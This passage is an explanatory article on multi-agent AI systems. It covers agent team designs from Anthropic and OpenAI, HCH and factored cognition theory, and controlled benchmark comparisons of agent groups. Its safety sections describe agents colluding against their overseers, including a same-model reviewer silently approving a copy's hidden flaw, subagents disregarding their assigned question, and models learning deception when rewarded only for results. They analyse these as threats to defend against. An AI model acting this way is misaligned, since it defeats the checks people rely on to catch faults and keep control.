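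Anthropic's five teammates can write whenever they like, but a debate can also run in rounds. According to Rijo, Microsoft's AutoGen, a toolkit for building groups of agents, can give agents turns in a fixed order or have a model choose the next speaker. The group stops when it meets a set condition, such as an agent writing "APPROVE". Rounds mostly solve the problem of late messages, because each agent reads the previous contributions before speaking, but an agent with an urgent finding has to wait its turn.

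### Anthropic's five patterns

Anthropic's April 2026 classification overlaps with these arrangements but also includes some delegation. Its five patterns are generator-verifier, orchestrator-subagent, agent teams, message bus and shared state.

In the generator-verifier pattern, one agent produces something and another checks it against set criteria. If the work fails, the verifier returns it with feedback, and the two repeat this until the work passes or they reach a limit. One of Anthropic's examples is a reply to a customer, which the verifier checks for accuracy, tone and unanswered questions. A verifier told only to check whether the work is "good" will tend to approve anything. The agents can also keep repeating the process without progress if the generator can't fix the problem.

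Orchestrator-subagent is the delegation scheme from the previous section. "Agent teams" are the long-lived teammates from the first section. They take tasks from a shared queue, and each could, for example, move one part of a large program to a new framework. Unlike Claude Code's teammates, they can't easily share findings.

The message bus and shared state are the patterns closest to free messaging. Anthropic prefers the bus when each event should trigger some action, and shared state when agents build on each other's findings over time. Shared state has no coordinator whose failure would stop the whole system, although it still depends on the store working. For most uses, Anthropic recommends starting with orchestrator-subagent because it handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. Developers can then add another pattern where it works poorly, such as shared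 state for a subtask that needs close collaboration.

### Claude Code's agent teams

Claude Code's agent teams are a detailed public example of agents that message each other. Each team has a lead, a task list and direct messaging. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic describes roughly this sequence.

1. The user describes a job to the lead, which is the main Claude Code session. The lead divides it into tasks and starts teammates, each with a name, a starting prompt and its own context window. Teammates load the project's standing instructions but not the lead's conversation.
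2. The lead puts the tasks on a shared list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and it can depend on others. No teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete.
3. The lead assigns a task, or a teammate takes the next available one. The program locks the file during a claim, so two teammates can't take the same task at once.
4. Teammates work and write to each other or to the lead as needed. The program delivers these messages automatically, without the lead having to check for them.
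5. A teammate that finishes and stops automatically sends the lead a notification with its final answer. It stays available for more work.
6. The lead combines the findings. It can ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate can agree or refuse with an explanation.

Step 5 returns a final answer, much as delegation does. The team setup also lets teammates message each other before that point, and lets them pick up new work without a new brief from the lead.

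The program still lets only the lead start or manage teammates, and teammates can't create teams of their own. The user can also write to a teammate directly, so a teammate may get new instructions from the user, the lead or another teammate.

Anthropic recommends three to five teammates for most work, with five or six tasks each. Additional teammates use more tokens and make conflicts more likely, and Anthropic warns that three focused teammates often do better than five scattered ones. It suggests starting with research or code review, where agents can explore in parallel without overwriting each other's work.

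Most of the problems Anthropic lists come from the models' judgment. A teammate may fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. The lock very reliably prevents two agents from claiming the same task, but it can't ensure that they update the list. A teammate may also stop after an error instead of recovering. The lead may start doing the teammates' tasks itself, or decide that the team has finished while tasks remain.

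A team can also form when a user expects ordinary delegation and hasn't asked for direct messaging. While the feature is on, a named subagent that Claude starts from the main session usually becomes a teammate, and Claude can choose to name subagents on its own.

### OpenAI's multi-agent interface

OpenAI's multi-agent interface for developers starts from delegation and adds messages. OpenAI gives the root agent and its subagents six actions for this:

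| Action | Effect |
| :- | :- |
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and gives it its first task |
| `send_message` | Queues a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing agent other than the root more work, and starts or resumes its turn |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update in the calling agent's mailbox |
| `interrupt_agent` | Interrupts another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
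| `list_agents` | Shows the agents, their status and the latest task message each one received |

Unlike `send_message`, `followup_task` can wake an agent that has finished its work. In the login review, the security reviewer could use `send_message` while the speed reviewer was still measuring. If the speed reviewer had already finished, the message would wait, so the security reviewer would need `followup_task` to get a new measurement. It could use `list_agents` to check whether the speed reviewer had finished.

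Each agent's name shows its place in a tree. If the test reviewer started an agent to run the tests, the names might be:

```
/root
├── /root/security
├── /root/speed
└── /root/tests
    └── /root/tests/runner
```

The name `/root/tests/runner` shows that `/root/tests` created this agent and so gets its result. Messages don't have to follow the tree. The security reviewer can message `/root/speed` directly, though both return their final answers to `/root`.

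A new subagent in Codex can start with none of its parent's conversation, the last few turns or all of it, according to Shi.

An agent receives each message with its type, sender, recipient and text. An agent can send a MESSAGE to share something with another agent, such as a question, a warning or a partial result, and then keep working. A FINAL_ANSWER is the result a subagent gives at the end of its turn, which the program automatically delivers to the parent. A NEW_TASK gives a subagent work to do. OpenAI encrypts the text of these messages in the record it gives the developer's application.

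These labels help the parent tell unfinished work from a finished result. Suppose the speed reviewer sends the root a MESSAGE that repeat logins are eight times faster, and then learns about the locked accounts. The root should treat that figure as provisional and wait for the FINAL_ANSWER. But "final" only means that the subagent has finished its turn. The answer can still be wrong, and a `followup_task` can make the same subagent produce another later.

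The same distinction matters for `wait_agent`, because a parent that waits may receive a question instead of a result and then have to decide whether to answer or wait again. OpenAI warns developers who use its related service for hosted agents that a completed wait action doesn't mean the subagent has finished its task.

The interface gives all agents the same model and tools. This makes it easy for any of them to take on new work, but it doesn't let a developer restrict file editing to one agent. By default, it allows up to three subagents to be active at once, with no fixed limit on the total a run can create.

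### What breaks, and what the remedies cost

Schmid thinks every agent in a messaging team needs a very capable model, because each one has to decide when to write, what to include and when to report back. Under delegation, the parent makes most of these decisions. The failures Schmid lists include writing to the wrong agent, forgetting to report completion and getting stuck in loops. Better models should help with these, but agents working at the same time also run into problems that depend on how the program stores files and delivers messages. Most remedies take away some of the freedom that messaging gives agents.

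**Two agents editing one file.** Suppose two agents open the same file. One adds a security check and saves the file. The other adds a timer to the old version and saves that, which deletes the security check. Each edit was correct on its own. A message could have prevented the loss only if it had arrived between the two saves and the second agent had reread the file.

Anthropic recommends giving each teammate its own set of files. This prevents overwrites as long as the agents edit only their own files, but an agent that needs a change in another agent's file has to ask and wait. In the login review, the fix affects both the login service and the tool that locks accounts. If those had different owners, two agents would have to agree on a small fix.

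A lock is more flexible because any agent can edit the file, but only one at a time. The others have to wait, and an agent that stops while holding the lock can block them all. Two agents can also block each other if each is waiting for a file the other has locked. Another remedy is to give each agent its own copy of the code, which Claude Code can do for subagents. Agents then can't overwrite each other's work, but they also can't see each other's latest changes, and someone has to combine the copies at the end. OpenAI suggests using parallel agents first for work that is mostly reading, which avoids much of the problem.

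Messages can go out of date after they are sent. If the test reviewer reports that all tests pass and another agent then changes the code, the report no longer describes the current code, but it stays in the recipients' contexts and still looks like a fact. Task lists have the same weakness when agents forget to update them.

Agents can say in a message which version of the code they tested, and recipients can check whether the code has changed since. Checking is safer than trusting the message, but it takes extra tool calls and some of the time that the message saved. If agents had to recheck everything, most reports would be little more than suggestions about where to look.

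**Messages can arrive too late.** If the speed reviewer reads about the security flaw after the parent has sent the final review, the message doesn't help the developer. The parent can avoid this by waiting for every reviewer to finish and asking whether any finding changes another reviewer's conclusion, but that brings back much of the delay of delegation. Interrupting an agent gets its attention sooner, but it stops work that may be nearly done. An agent that interrupts others for every small discovery could slow the whole group.

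Agents that message each other freely can keep replying indefinitely without making progress, even when each reply seems reasonable. An agent may answer a message just to acknowledge it, and the recipient may then acknowledge that reply. Anthropic describes a version of this problem in shared state, where one agent posts a finding, another posts a follow-up, and the first responds to the follow-up.

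A simple model shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose that each message leads to r new messages on average. One initial message then produces an expected total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, the total is 2 messages. If r is 0.9, it is 10, and if r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. An agent in a mesh can answer one message by writing to several others, so r can easily be above 1 for a while. Real agents won't keep r constant, but the model shows why telling them to skip polite replies can reduce the total so much.

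Programs can also limit the traffic directly. For messages between separate sessions, Claude Code restricts how often one sender can repeat itself, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50 messages for the recipient. Anthropic says a message loop between two sessions therefore stops on its own. These limits can also drop a useful message during a busy period, so Claude Code tells the sender's agent not to resend it right away.

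Anthropic recommends giving agents that work through shared state a stopping rule from the start. The group might stop after a set time, after several rounds without a new finding, or when one designated agent decides that the answer is good enough. A time limit can cut off a discussion just before it becomes useful. Counting rounds without new findings requires a way to tell a new finding from a reworded old one. A designated agent can use more judgment, but the group then depends on one agent to decide when the work is done, much as subagents depend on a parent agent.

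## What a tree of questions and answers can compute, and why alignment researchers proposed it

The theory of delegation is older than today's agents. In January 2016, Paul Christiano, who researched AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people want), described an imaginary tree of people who answer a question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves. Alignment researchers wanted to know how hard a problem such a tree could solve and whether anyone could trust its answer.

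### Factored cognition

The research organization Ought introduces the idea with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can look up facts and do calculations, but you probably can't answer a question about a field of physics you've never heard of. Suppose you can also give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes too, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. If you use 100 copies and each of them uses 100 more, the group, including you, has 10,101 members and does about 2,500 hours of thinking, though no member thinks for more than 15 minutes.

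Factored cognition means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. The people or models doing them need little context and don't have to know what the whole job is.

Ought was interested in this because machine learning models learn from examples, and researchers can record people taking small, explicit steps but not one person thinking about a question for a thousand years. A model can learn to imitate those steps and then serve as the assistants in the next round. A person with better assistants can answer harder questions. This is the basis of Christiano's alignment plan, iterated distillation and amplification.

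### HCH

This process would ideally approach Christiano's tree. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a repost of a 2016 text, Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh with a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

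The definition doesn't always determine a single answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats what comes back, no copy ever works out an answer, and any answer is consistent with the definition. To avoid this, Hugh has to answer the easy questions himself and split the others into easier ones. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique answer when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

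Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as an example. One way to work it through the tree is:

```
351 × 5019?          → 1,761,669
├── 300 × 5019?      → 1,505,700
│   └── 3 × 5019?    → 15,057
├── 50 × 5019?       → 250,950
└── 1 × 5019?        → 5,019
```

To multiply 351 by 5019, the person at the top splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, asks for each part times 5019, and adds up the three answers. The copy working on 300 × 5019 asks for 3 × 5019 and appends two zeros, which it can do without knowing about 351.

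This is a very pure form of delegate-and-return. In a finite version, Ought gives the person at the top a budget of calls. They can pass part of it on with each question, and the copy returns whatever it doesn't use.

### What strong HCH adds

In the plain version, now called weak HCH, a copy receives a question as text and returns an answer as text, so it can't work with anything too long to read. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million items, which fails immediately because the list is too long to give to the first person.

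Strong HCH adds three things:

- **Continuing exchanges.** A person can send follow-up questions to a copy that has already answered.
- **References to data.** A message can contain a pointer, a label that stands for some data. A person can open it, or pass it on unread.
- **References to participants.** A message can also contain a pointer to another copy, so that the recipient can question that copy directly.

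Exchanges that continue over several messages are mostly a convenience. Weak HCH can imitate them by including the earlier conversation in the next question, as long as the conversation is short enough to read. Ought suggests something similar for experiments with real people, where a different person can take over by reading the record. References to data matter more, because they let people work on something that none of them could read in full.

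Strong HCH differs from free messaging in two ways. First, nobody can write to a copy that hasn't asked for anything. Second, a follow-up question creates a new version of the copy it goes to, which remembers the exchange, while the old version stays unchanged and available. In the login review, the parent could give the speed reviewer a pointer to the security reviewer, and the speed reviewer could use it to ask about locked accounts. But the security reviewer couldn't send a warning without being asked, and the parent's version of the security reviewer would never learn about the conversation.

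Ought chose this restriction to give each participant one simple duty, returning whatever is most helpful to the one who started it. Ought argues that this duty would be less clear if participants could change things elsewhere in the tree without going through a parent. The restriction also leads to duplicated work. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that a tree proving a theorem might prove the same intermediate result thousands of times in different branches.

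### How hard a problem the tree can solve

Computer scientists group problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with n, the length of the input. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, asked which classes HCH and several other alignment proposals could reach. Hubinger replaced the human with H, a program that can solve any problem in the class P but nothing harder, and trained a model M to predict what H would answer with M's help. If training works perfectly, then for every question q,

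M(q) = H(q, M)

This is the definition of HCH again. Hubinger counts a class as reached if, for every problem in it, H has some strategy that makes a perfectly trained M always answer correctly. Each class in this table contains the ones above it:

| Class | Which problems are in it | Method that reaches it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| P | A program can solve them in a number of steps that grows like a polynomial, such as n² | Imitating one person |
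| PSPACE | A program can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges |
| EXP | A program can solve them in a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power of a polynomial | Weak HCH |
| NEXP | A program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Some program always stops with the right answer, with no limit on time or memory | Strong HCH |

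Hubinger first proved only that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. The question to H contains the machine's current state and everything on its tape. H carries out one step and asks M about the result. M, imitating H, carries out the next step, and so on until the machine stops and its answer passes back up through the chain of questions. The whole tape must fit in the question, so the proof covers problems that need a polynomial amount of memory.

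A few days later, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) corrected the result upward. In this version, H asks what state the machine is in at step i and which symbol is under the head, instead of passing on the whole tape. To answer, a copy needs only the state at step i − 1, the symbol under the head, and the symbols to its left and right. It asks for those in turn, and the questions go back to step 0, where the answer is known. The machine may run for an exponential number of steps, but the number of a step is short to write down (10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits), so every question stays short enough for H to read.

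Hubinger adapted the first proof to strong HCH by replacing the written-out tape with pointers. Each copy sees the symbol under the head and a pointer to the tape on each side. The tape can then be any length, so the tree can run any program that eventually stops.

These are lower bounds, so each method might be able to do more than Hubinger proved. Ought points out that people working one after another, each leaving notes for the next, can also run any program if their notes can contain pointers. The result for strong HCH therefore doesn't favor a tree over a single agent that keeps files. It doesn't favor free messaging either, because a group of AI agents that message each other is itself a computer program, and strong HCH can run any program that stops. In principle, the schemes differ in the resources they use and in their reliability, rather than in which problems they can solve.

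### Why the proofs don't describe real models

Hubinger's proofs ignore the computation needed to run M. In the corrected proof, the number of questions in a literal tree at least roughly doubles with each step of the machine. Tracing 300 steps, which a laptop does in an instant, would take more questions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Storing the answers would avoid most of the repetition, but an exponentially long computation would still be infeasible.

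The proofs also assume that M is perfectly trained and that H never makes a mistake, which isn't true of real models and people. P is also a poor description of what a person can do, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, while people have fixed limits. Sorting a trillion numbers is in P, but nobody could do it by hand, and people can solve small examples of problems that are probably outside P. *Epistemology of HCH*, a post on how to interpret the idea, adds that the "H" is hard to formalize, since the hopes for HCH depend on a human who is cooperative, intelligent and reasonable.

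H also needs to know which program to run. The proofs show that a tree can carry out a known method in tiny steps, but not that it could find a method for designing a drug or settling an open question in physics, which is closer to what people want from AI.

The assumption about perfect training matters most for safety. Hubinger is clear that the results show only that M's answer would be right if training had worked perfectly, not that H could check it. A commenter on Hubinger's first post argued that this undermines the case for these proposals, because if no physical machine can reach the ideal, safety arguments about the ideal don't establish that any machine people build is safe. That objection seems right as far as it goes, and it means the safety argument has to work for imperfect agents too.

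### The safety argument, starting with small steps

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) quotes Christiano as saying that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures", meaning that something in the system pushes toward results people don't want. Christiano's plan is to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. He does not argue that a system made of safe parts must be safe.

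The first premise is that people can check small tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial contrasts systems trained on their final results with systems whose reasoning people supervise step by step. A model rewarded only for results may learn any method that gets them, including deception. If the steps are small enough to understand, people can reward good reasoning instead. In the multiplication example, a person can easily check that 3 × 5019 is 15,057.

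This requires problems that can be divided into small steps, and some may not be divisible that way. Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's plan, asked about a system made from copies of an agent that each run for at most one day. Some ideas seem to take a single person more than a day to learn. Christiano has guessed that a tree with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. That tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years, of work. The commenter who had asked for the estimate wasn't convinced, arguing that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, however many other people also have a day. Christiano said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The next section covers experiments that have since measured performance losses when groups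 of agents divide up sequential tasks.

The Turing machine proofs don't answer this objection, because the trivial steps they break any computation into are useless for safety. A person who changes one symbol on a tape can verify that they followed the rule, but can't tell whether the program they are helping to run is designing a vaccine or a weapon. Checking a step is reassuring only if the step is meaningful to the person checking it, which is a much stronger requirement than being small.

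Errors can also come from the way a question is split. Suppose the person at the top of the multiplication forgets the 1 and asks only for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. Both answers and the addition are correct, but the total is 5,019 too low. Checking the copies' work would not reveal the error. Ought acknowledges more generally that every participant can do well with the context it has while the whole computation fails, because nobody sees the whole problem. The delegated login review failed in much the same way.

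Ought suggests letting participants inspect the tree. A person could open a record of all the questions and answers and ask other copies to look for gaps. But the record of a large tree is too big for anyone to read, so the participants would have to divide up the inspection, and they could divide it badly. Ought worries that a system may need to be good at this kind of reasoning before it can use it to fix its mistakes.

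### Short tasks and long plans

The second premise is that an agent with a narrow context can't easily pursue a long-range plan. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued against building AI as a single all-purpose agent, includes this premise in what he calls role architectures. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) divides a large project into four roles. Several AI systems compete to propose plans. People choose between the plans, with advice from other systems that look for problems. Specialized agents carry out the chosen plan in small stages, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

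Each agent does a bounded task and doesn't carry its history into the next one. An agent that wanted to gain power over several months would have nowhere to store its plan. Its goals might still be bad, but it would have to achieve them within one task, using only the inputs and actions that the task allows.

The main weakness is that a short task can produce a long plan. An agent could write a ten-year strategy in a few minutes, and other agents could follow it without remembering who wrote it. Drexler relies on people and competing critics to catch bad plans early. In most of today's coding tools, a parent agent judges the plans itself, so the tools have bounded subagents without this safeguard. The parent is also less bounded than its subagents, since it holds the overall goal and may work for hours. Shared files further weaken the premise that agents are bounded, because they preserve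 information that no single agent remembers.

An agent asked a narrow question may still care about other things. *Epistemology of HCH* discusses an argument by Joe Collman, originally about debate, that a person who wants to do the most good may not answer the question they were asked. If Hugh knows a cure for some type of cancer, he might return that instead of his opinion of a movie review. This example is benign, but a copy with a mistaken idea of what matters could also disregard its question. In a large tree, some copies will return urgent messages for the person at the top, and the most persuasive messages are the most likely to reach that person, whether or not they are true.

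### Collusion between separate agents

The third premise is that agents in separate roles will find it hard to collude, meaning to cooperate secretly against the people they work for. Without it, a second agent that checks the first adds little protection, since both might be in on the deception. Drexler lists six pairs of conditions:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
| :- | :- |
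| Few agents | Many agents |
| It works even if some agents refuse | One refusal is enough to stop it |
| Agents have similar histories and goals | Agents have different histories or opposed goals |
| Any agent can communicate with any other | Information flows through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe |
| All agents know these circumstances | Agents don't share this knowledge |

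Drexler argues that the right-hand column is also good engineering. Developers already want several competing answers, critics who look for faults, and few unnecessary connections between components.

Delegation does better than free messaging on two items on this list, communication and repetition, because agents that message freely can make proposals, see who goes along with them, and try again. Free messaging may involve more agents, but that helps only if any one of them can expose the others and has a reason to do so.

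Both schemes usually do badly on similarity, since the agents often run on the same model. Identical copies may not need to communicate to collude. Suppose one copy writes code with a hidden flaw that serves a goal they share, and another copy reviews it. If the reviewer recognizes the flaw, it can work out what the writer was doing by considering what it would have done itself, and then approve the code without any message from the writer.

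A broader objection is that very capable systems might cooperate even if they were different, as long as each could predict the others well enough and all would gain. Drexler proposes designing the setup so that they don't all gain, for example by rewarding a critic for exposing the system it checks. Whether this would work for systems much smarter than people is still disputed, and neither side has a proof. A later section covers some direct evidence of collusion between current agents.

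HCH and role architectures conflict on how similar the participants should be. HCH consists entirely of copies of one person, Hugh. That is fine if Hugh is trustworthy, because copies that cooperate with each other are acting on his behalf. In role architectures, Drexler assumes that none of the AI systems is trustworthy and relies on the differences between them. A developer who starts ten subagents from one model gets the similarity of HCH without knowing that the model is as trustworthy as Hugh. Using models from several companies would make the subagents more different, but those models learn from much of the same text and may still share some faults.

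## Controlled tests of the two schemes on the same tasks

A fair test of how much real agents gain or lose by working in groups keeps the tasks, tools and budget the same and changes only the connections between agents. Theory can't settle the question, and neither can comparisons like Anthropic's 90.2% result, which didn't control for computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large controlled test run at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

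### Five arrangements, six kinds of task

The test compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Closest scheme |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Single | One agent does everything | Neither |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and the program joins their answers without comparing them | Delegation without checking |
| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work, for up to five rounds | Delegation with checking |
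| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus | Messaging between equals |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs subagents that can also exchange some messages | Mixed scheme |

Decentralized groups come closest to free messaging, but they debate in scheduled rounds, so no agent can interrupt another, send a warning too late or start an endless exchange of replies. The test therefore shows what happens when different agents may talk to each other, but provides little evidence about letting them do so at any time.

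The tasks came from six existing benchmarks. Agents answered questions about companies' finances, searched the web for facts spread over several sites, did office work such as managing calendars and email, crafted items in the game Minecraft, fixed reported bugs in real software, and did jobs on a command line. Kim and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the last two with eight, because Anthropic had withdrawn one by then. They tested each model in five arrangements on each benchmark, which makes 180 configurations for the first four benchmarks and 80 for the last two. Each configuration covered 50 to 100 tasks on the first four, but only 20 on the last two.

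Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same amount of computation, and they report a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But the computation doesn't seem to have been fully matched. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three subagents taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralized groups, at nearly the same success rate, which would be impossible if both used the same total number of tokens. If the groups did have more computation, the results probably make them look better against single agents than they would on equal terms.

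### The kind of task mattered most

This table gives the single agent's average success rate on five of the benchmarks, followed by each group's relative change from it:

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
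| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

The +80.8% in finance, for example, is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. On the command-line jobs, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, independent agents 35.0% and centralized groups 27.8%.

Centralized and decentralized groups scored within 5 percentage points of each other on all five tasks in the table. Centralized groups led by 2.2 points in finance and 1.2 in software repair, while decentralized groups led by 2.8 in web search, 4.3 in office work and 5.0 in crafting. Some of these gaps are tiny. In software repair, eight models attempted 20 tasks each, so the gap is about two attempts out of 160.

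The overall averages are even closer, at 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% for centralized groups and 47.7% for decentralized ones. The first two averages match those for the first four benchmarks alone, so they probably leave out the two later ones, on which centralized groups did worse than a single agent. Choosing between a parent and a debate made much less difference than choosing which tasks to give to a group instead of a single agent.

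Independent agents did clearly worse, averaging 37.0%. This is a reason not to delegate work and then just paste the answers together, as the careless parent did in the login review. But it doesn't show how much checking helps by itself, because centralized groups also had an orchestrator to divide the work and several rounds to correct it.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

One of the crafting tasks was to make a diorite wall, which requires six blocks of diorite in two rows of three. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the blocks onto the crafting grid and make the wall.

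A centralized group split the same task among three subagents. One researched the recipe, although looking it up is instant. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third made the wall, which was the only necessary subtask. The group also used part of its budget on messages about the other two subtasks.

The finance questions are easier to divide. For a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, looked at some official filings, and then kept moving from source to source without covering enough of them. In a centralized group, one subagent studied news and regulation, another studied the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator could combine their findings at the end. Groups did better than single agents with models from all three companies. With Google's models,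 for instance, success rose from 28% to 74%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the important difference between finance and crafting is how much each step depends on the one before. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because the two score almost the same on their complexity scale of 0 to 1 (0.407 for finance and 0.419 for crafting). Their conclusion fits the results, but they based the complexity scores partly on how groups performed, so the scale isn't independent evidence.

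The crafting losses are also relevant to factored cognition, which depends on splitting problems into small parts. They show that splitting can do serious harm, though the tasks may still have been possible to split well. In an ordinary product, a parent agent can see that a job has only three steps and do it alone. Kim and colleagues fixed the size of each group in advance, so their crafting results mostly show how much worse agents do as a group on tasks that a sensible parent would do alone.

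### What coordination cost

Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead as the extra turns a group takes compared with a single agent:

overhead = (group's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Centralized groups took 27.7 turns, or 285% more, and decentralized groups took 26.1, or 263% more. Independent agents, which never exchange messages, took 58% more turns than a single agent.

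The debate among equals took slightly fewer turns than the star around a parent, but these groups were very small. Three debating agents have three links between them, and so do an orchestrator and its three subagents. A mesh has far more links than a star only when there are many more agents.

Hybrid groups, which combined a parent with messages between subagents, had the highest overhead, 515%, and succeeded 45.2% of the time. Their overhead was nearly twice that of groups with only a parent or only a debate, and their success rate was no better on average. This is discouraging for mixed schemes, which Claude Code and Codex now offer. The result may not apply to them directly, because their agents decide when to send messages, while the hybrid groups had set phases for messaging.

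Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve relating the number of turns to the number of agents, n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, six agents would take about 69 turns and ten about 157. Kim and colleagues argue that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a group grows beyond three or four. In their own trial of groups of up to nine agents, however, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized groups peaked earlier, and centralized ones gained little beyond five. The best size evidently depends on the model, and the formula is an unreliable guide to large groups because it comes from averages over a few small ones.

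### Two ways to count errors

Kim and colleagues measured how groups amplify errors in two ways, which gave very different results. The task-level measure divides a group's failure rate by a single agent's. In crafting, single agents failed 43.2% of the time and centralized groups failed 71.8%, so the measure is 1.66. In finance it is 0.57, because the group failed less often than a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the typical value at about 1.1 to 1.3.

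The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. With a single agent set at 1, it was 4.4 for centralized groups, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralized and 17.2 for independent.

The average success rates imply that independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The number is also hard to interpret because it is supposed to reflect failures between agents, and independent agents don't interact. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any check, which lets each agent's mistakes go straight into the final answer.

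The trace-level measure predicted success poorly. It had no significant effect once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other variables they measured (p = 0.66). It was associated with lower success mainly on tasks that a single agent already did well. The ranking of the arrangements on this measure, with centralized groups lowest, may still reflect how well a parent contains mistakes, but it doesn't translate into a clear advantage in finished tasks.

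A breakdown by type of error is easier to relate to the two schemes:

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulating numerical mistakes | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Misunderstandings or conflicts between agents | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

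The third row resembles what went wrong in the login review, where the final recommendation ignored a flaw that one reviewer had found. A parent can lose details that subagents discover, but in this test centralized groups left out less than a single agent did. This may be because the orchestrator reads the findings side by side, while a single agent may have found the first of them many steps earlier. In hybrid groups, misunderstandings and conflicts between agents rose to 12.4%, which may help explain why their extra communication wasn't worthwhile.

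### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all 260 configurations to find out what predicts success. In simplified form, the direct effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success on the same task, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, adding agents tends to hurt. A group has fewer failures left to fix, but it still has to pay for coordination.

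This saturation effect is Kim and colleagues' most robust finding, as they say themselves. On the two later benchmarks, the 45% rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The rule is still only a rough guide, because the uncertainty range around the 0.040 includes zero and the threshold could easily be somewhere else.

The effect also looks weaker under a stricter statistical test. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations from six benchmarks provide less evidence than 260 independent results would. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this, the term that combines single-agent success with the number of agents was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor (p = 0.004), but this mostly means that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a group.

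The threshold has exceptions in both directions. Single agents succeeded at 62.9% of the office tasks, well above the threshold, yet decentralized groups still did better. Single agents succeeded at only 34.4% of the command-line jobs, but centralized groups did worse. A low single-agent score leaves room for a group to help, but the task also has to divide well.

The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried three models it hadn't covered, the formula favored hybrid groups for all three, and hybrid groups weren't the best for any of them. The actual results, on web search, were:

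| Model | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

Each scheme scores higher in one comparison, and they tie in the third. Each score comes from about 100 tasks, so chance alone typically moves it by around five points, and the table doesn't show that either scheme is better.

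All the models in these tests, including the last three, date from 2025 or earlier, and it isn't obvious which way newer ones would shift the results. A better model raises the single agent's score, which leaves less for a group to add, but it may also be better at deciding what to tell other agents. Schmid considers direct messaging between agents one of the patterns that were too fragile until better models made them practical.

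### Giving one agent the same thinking budget
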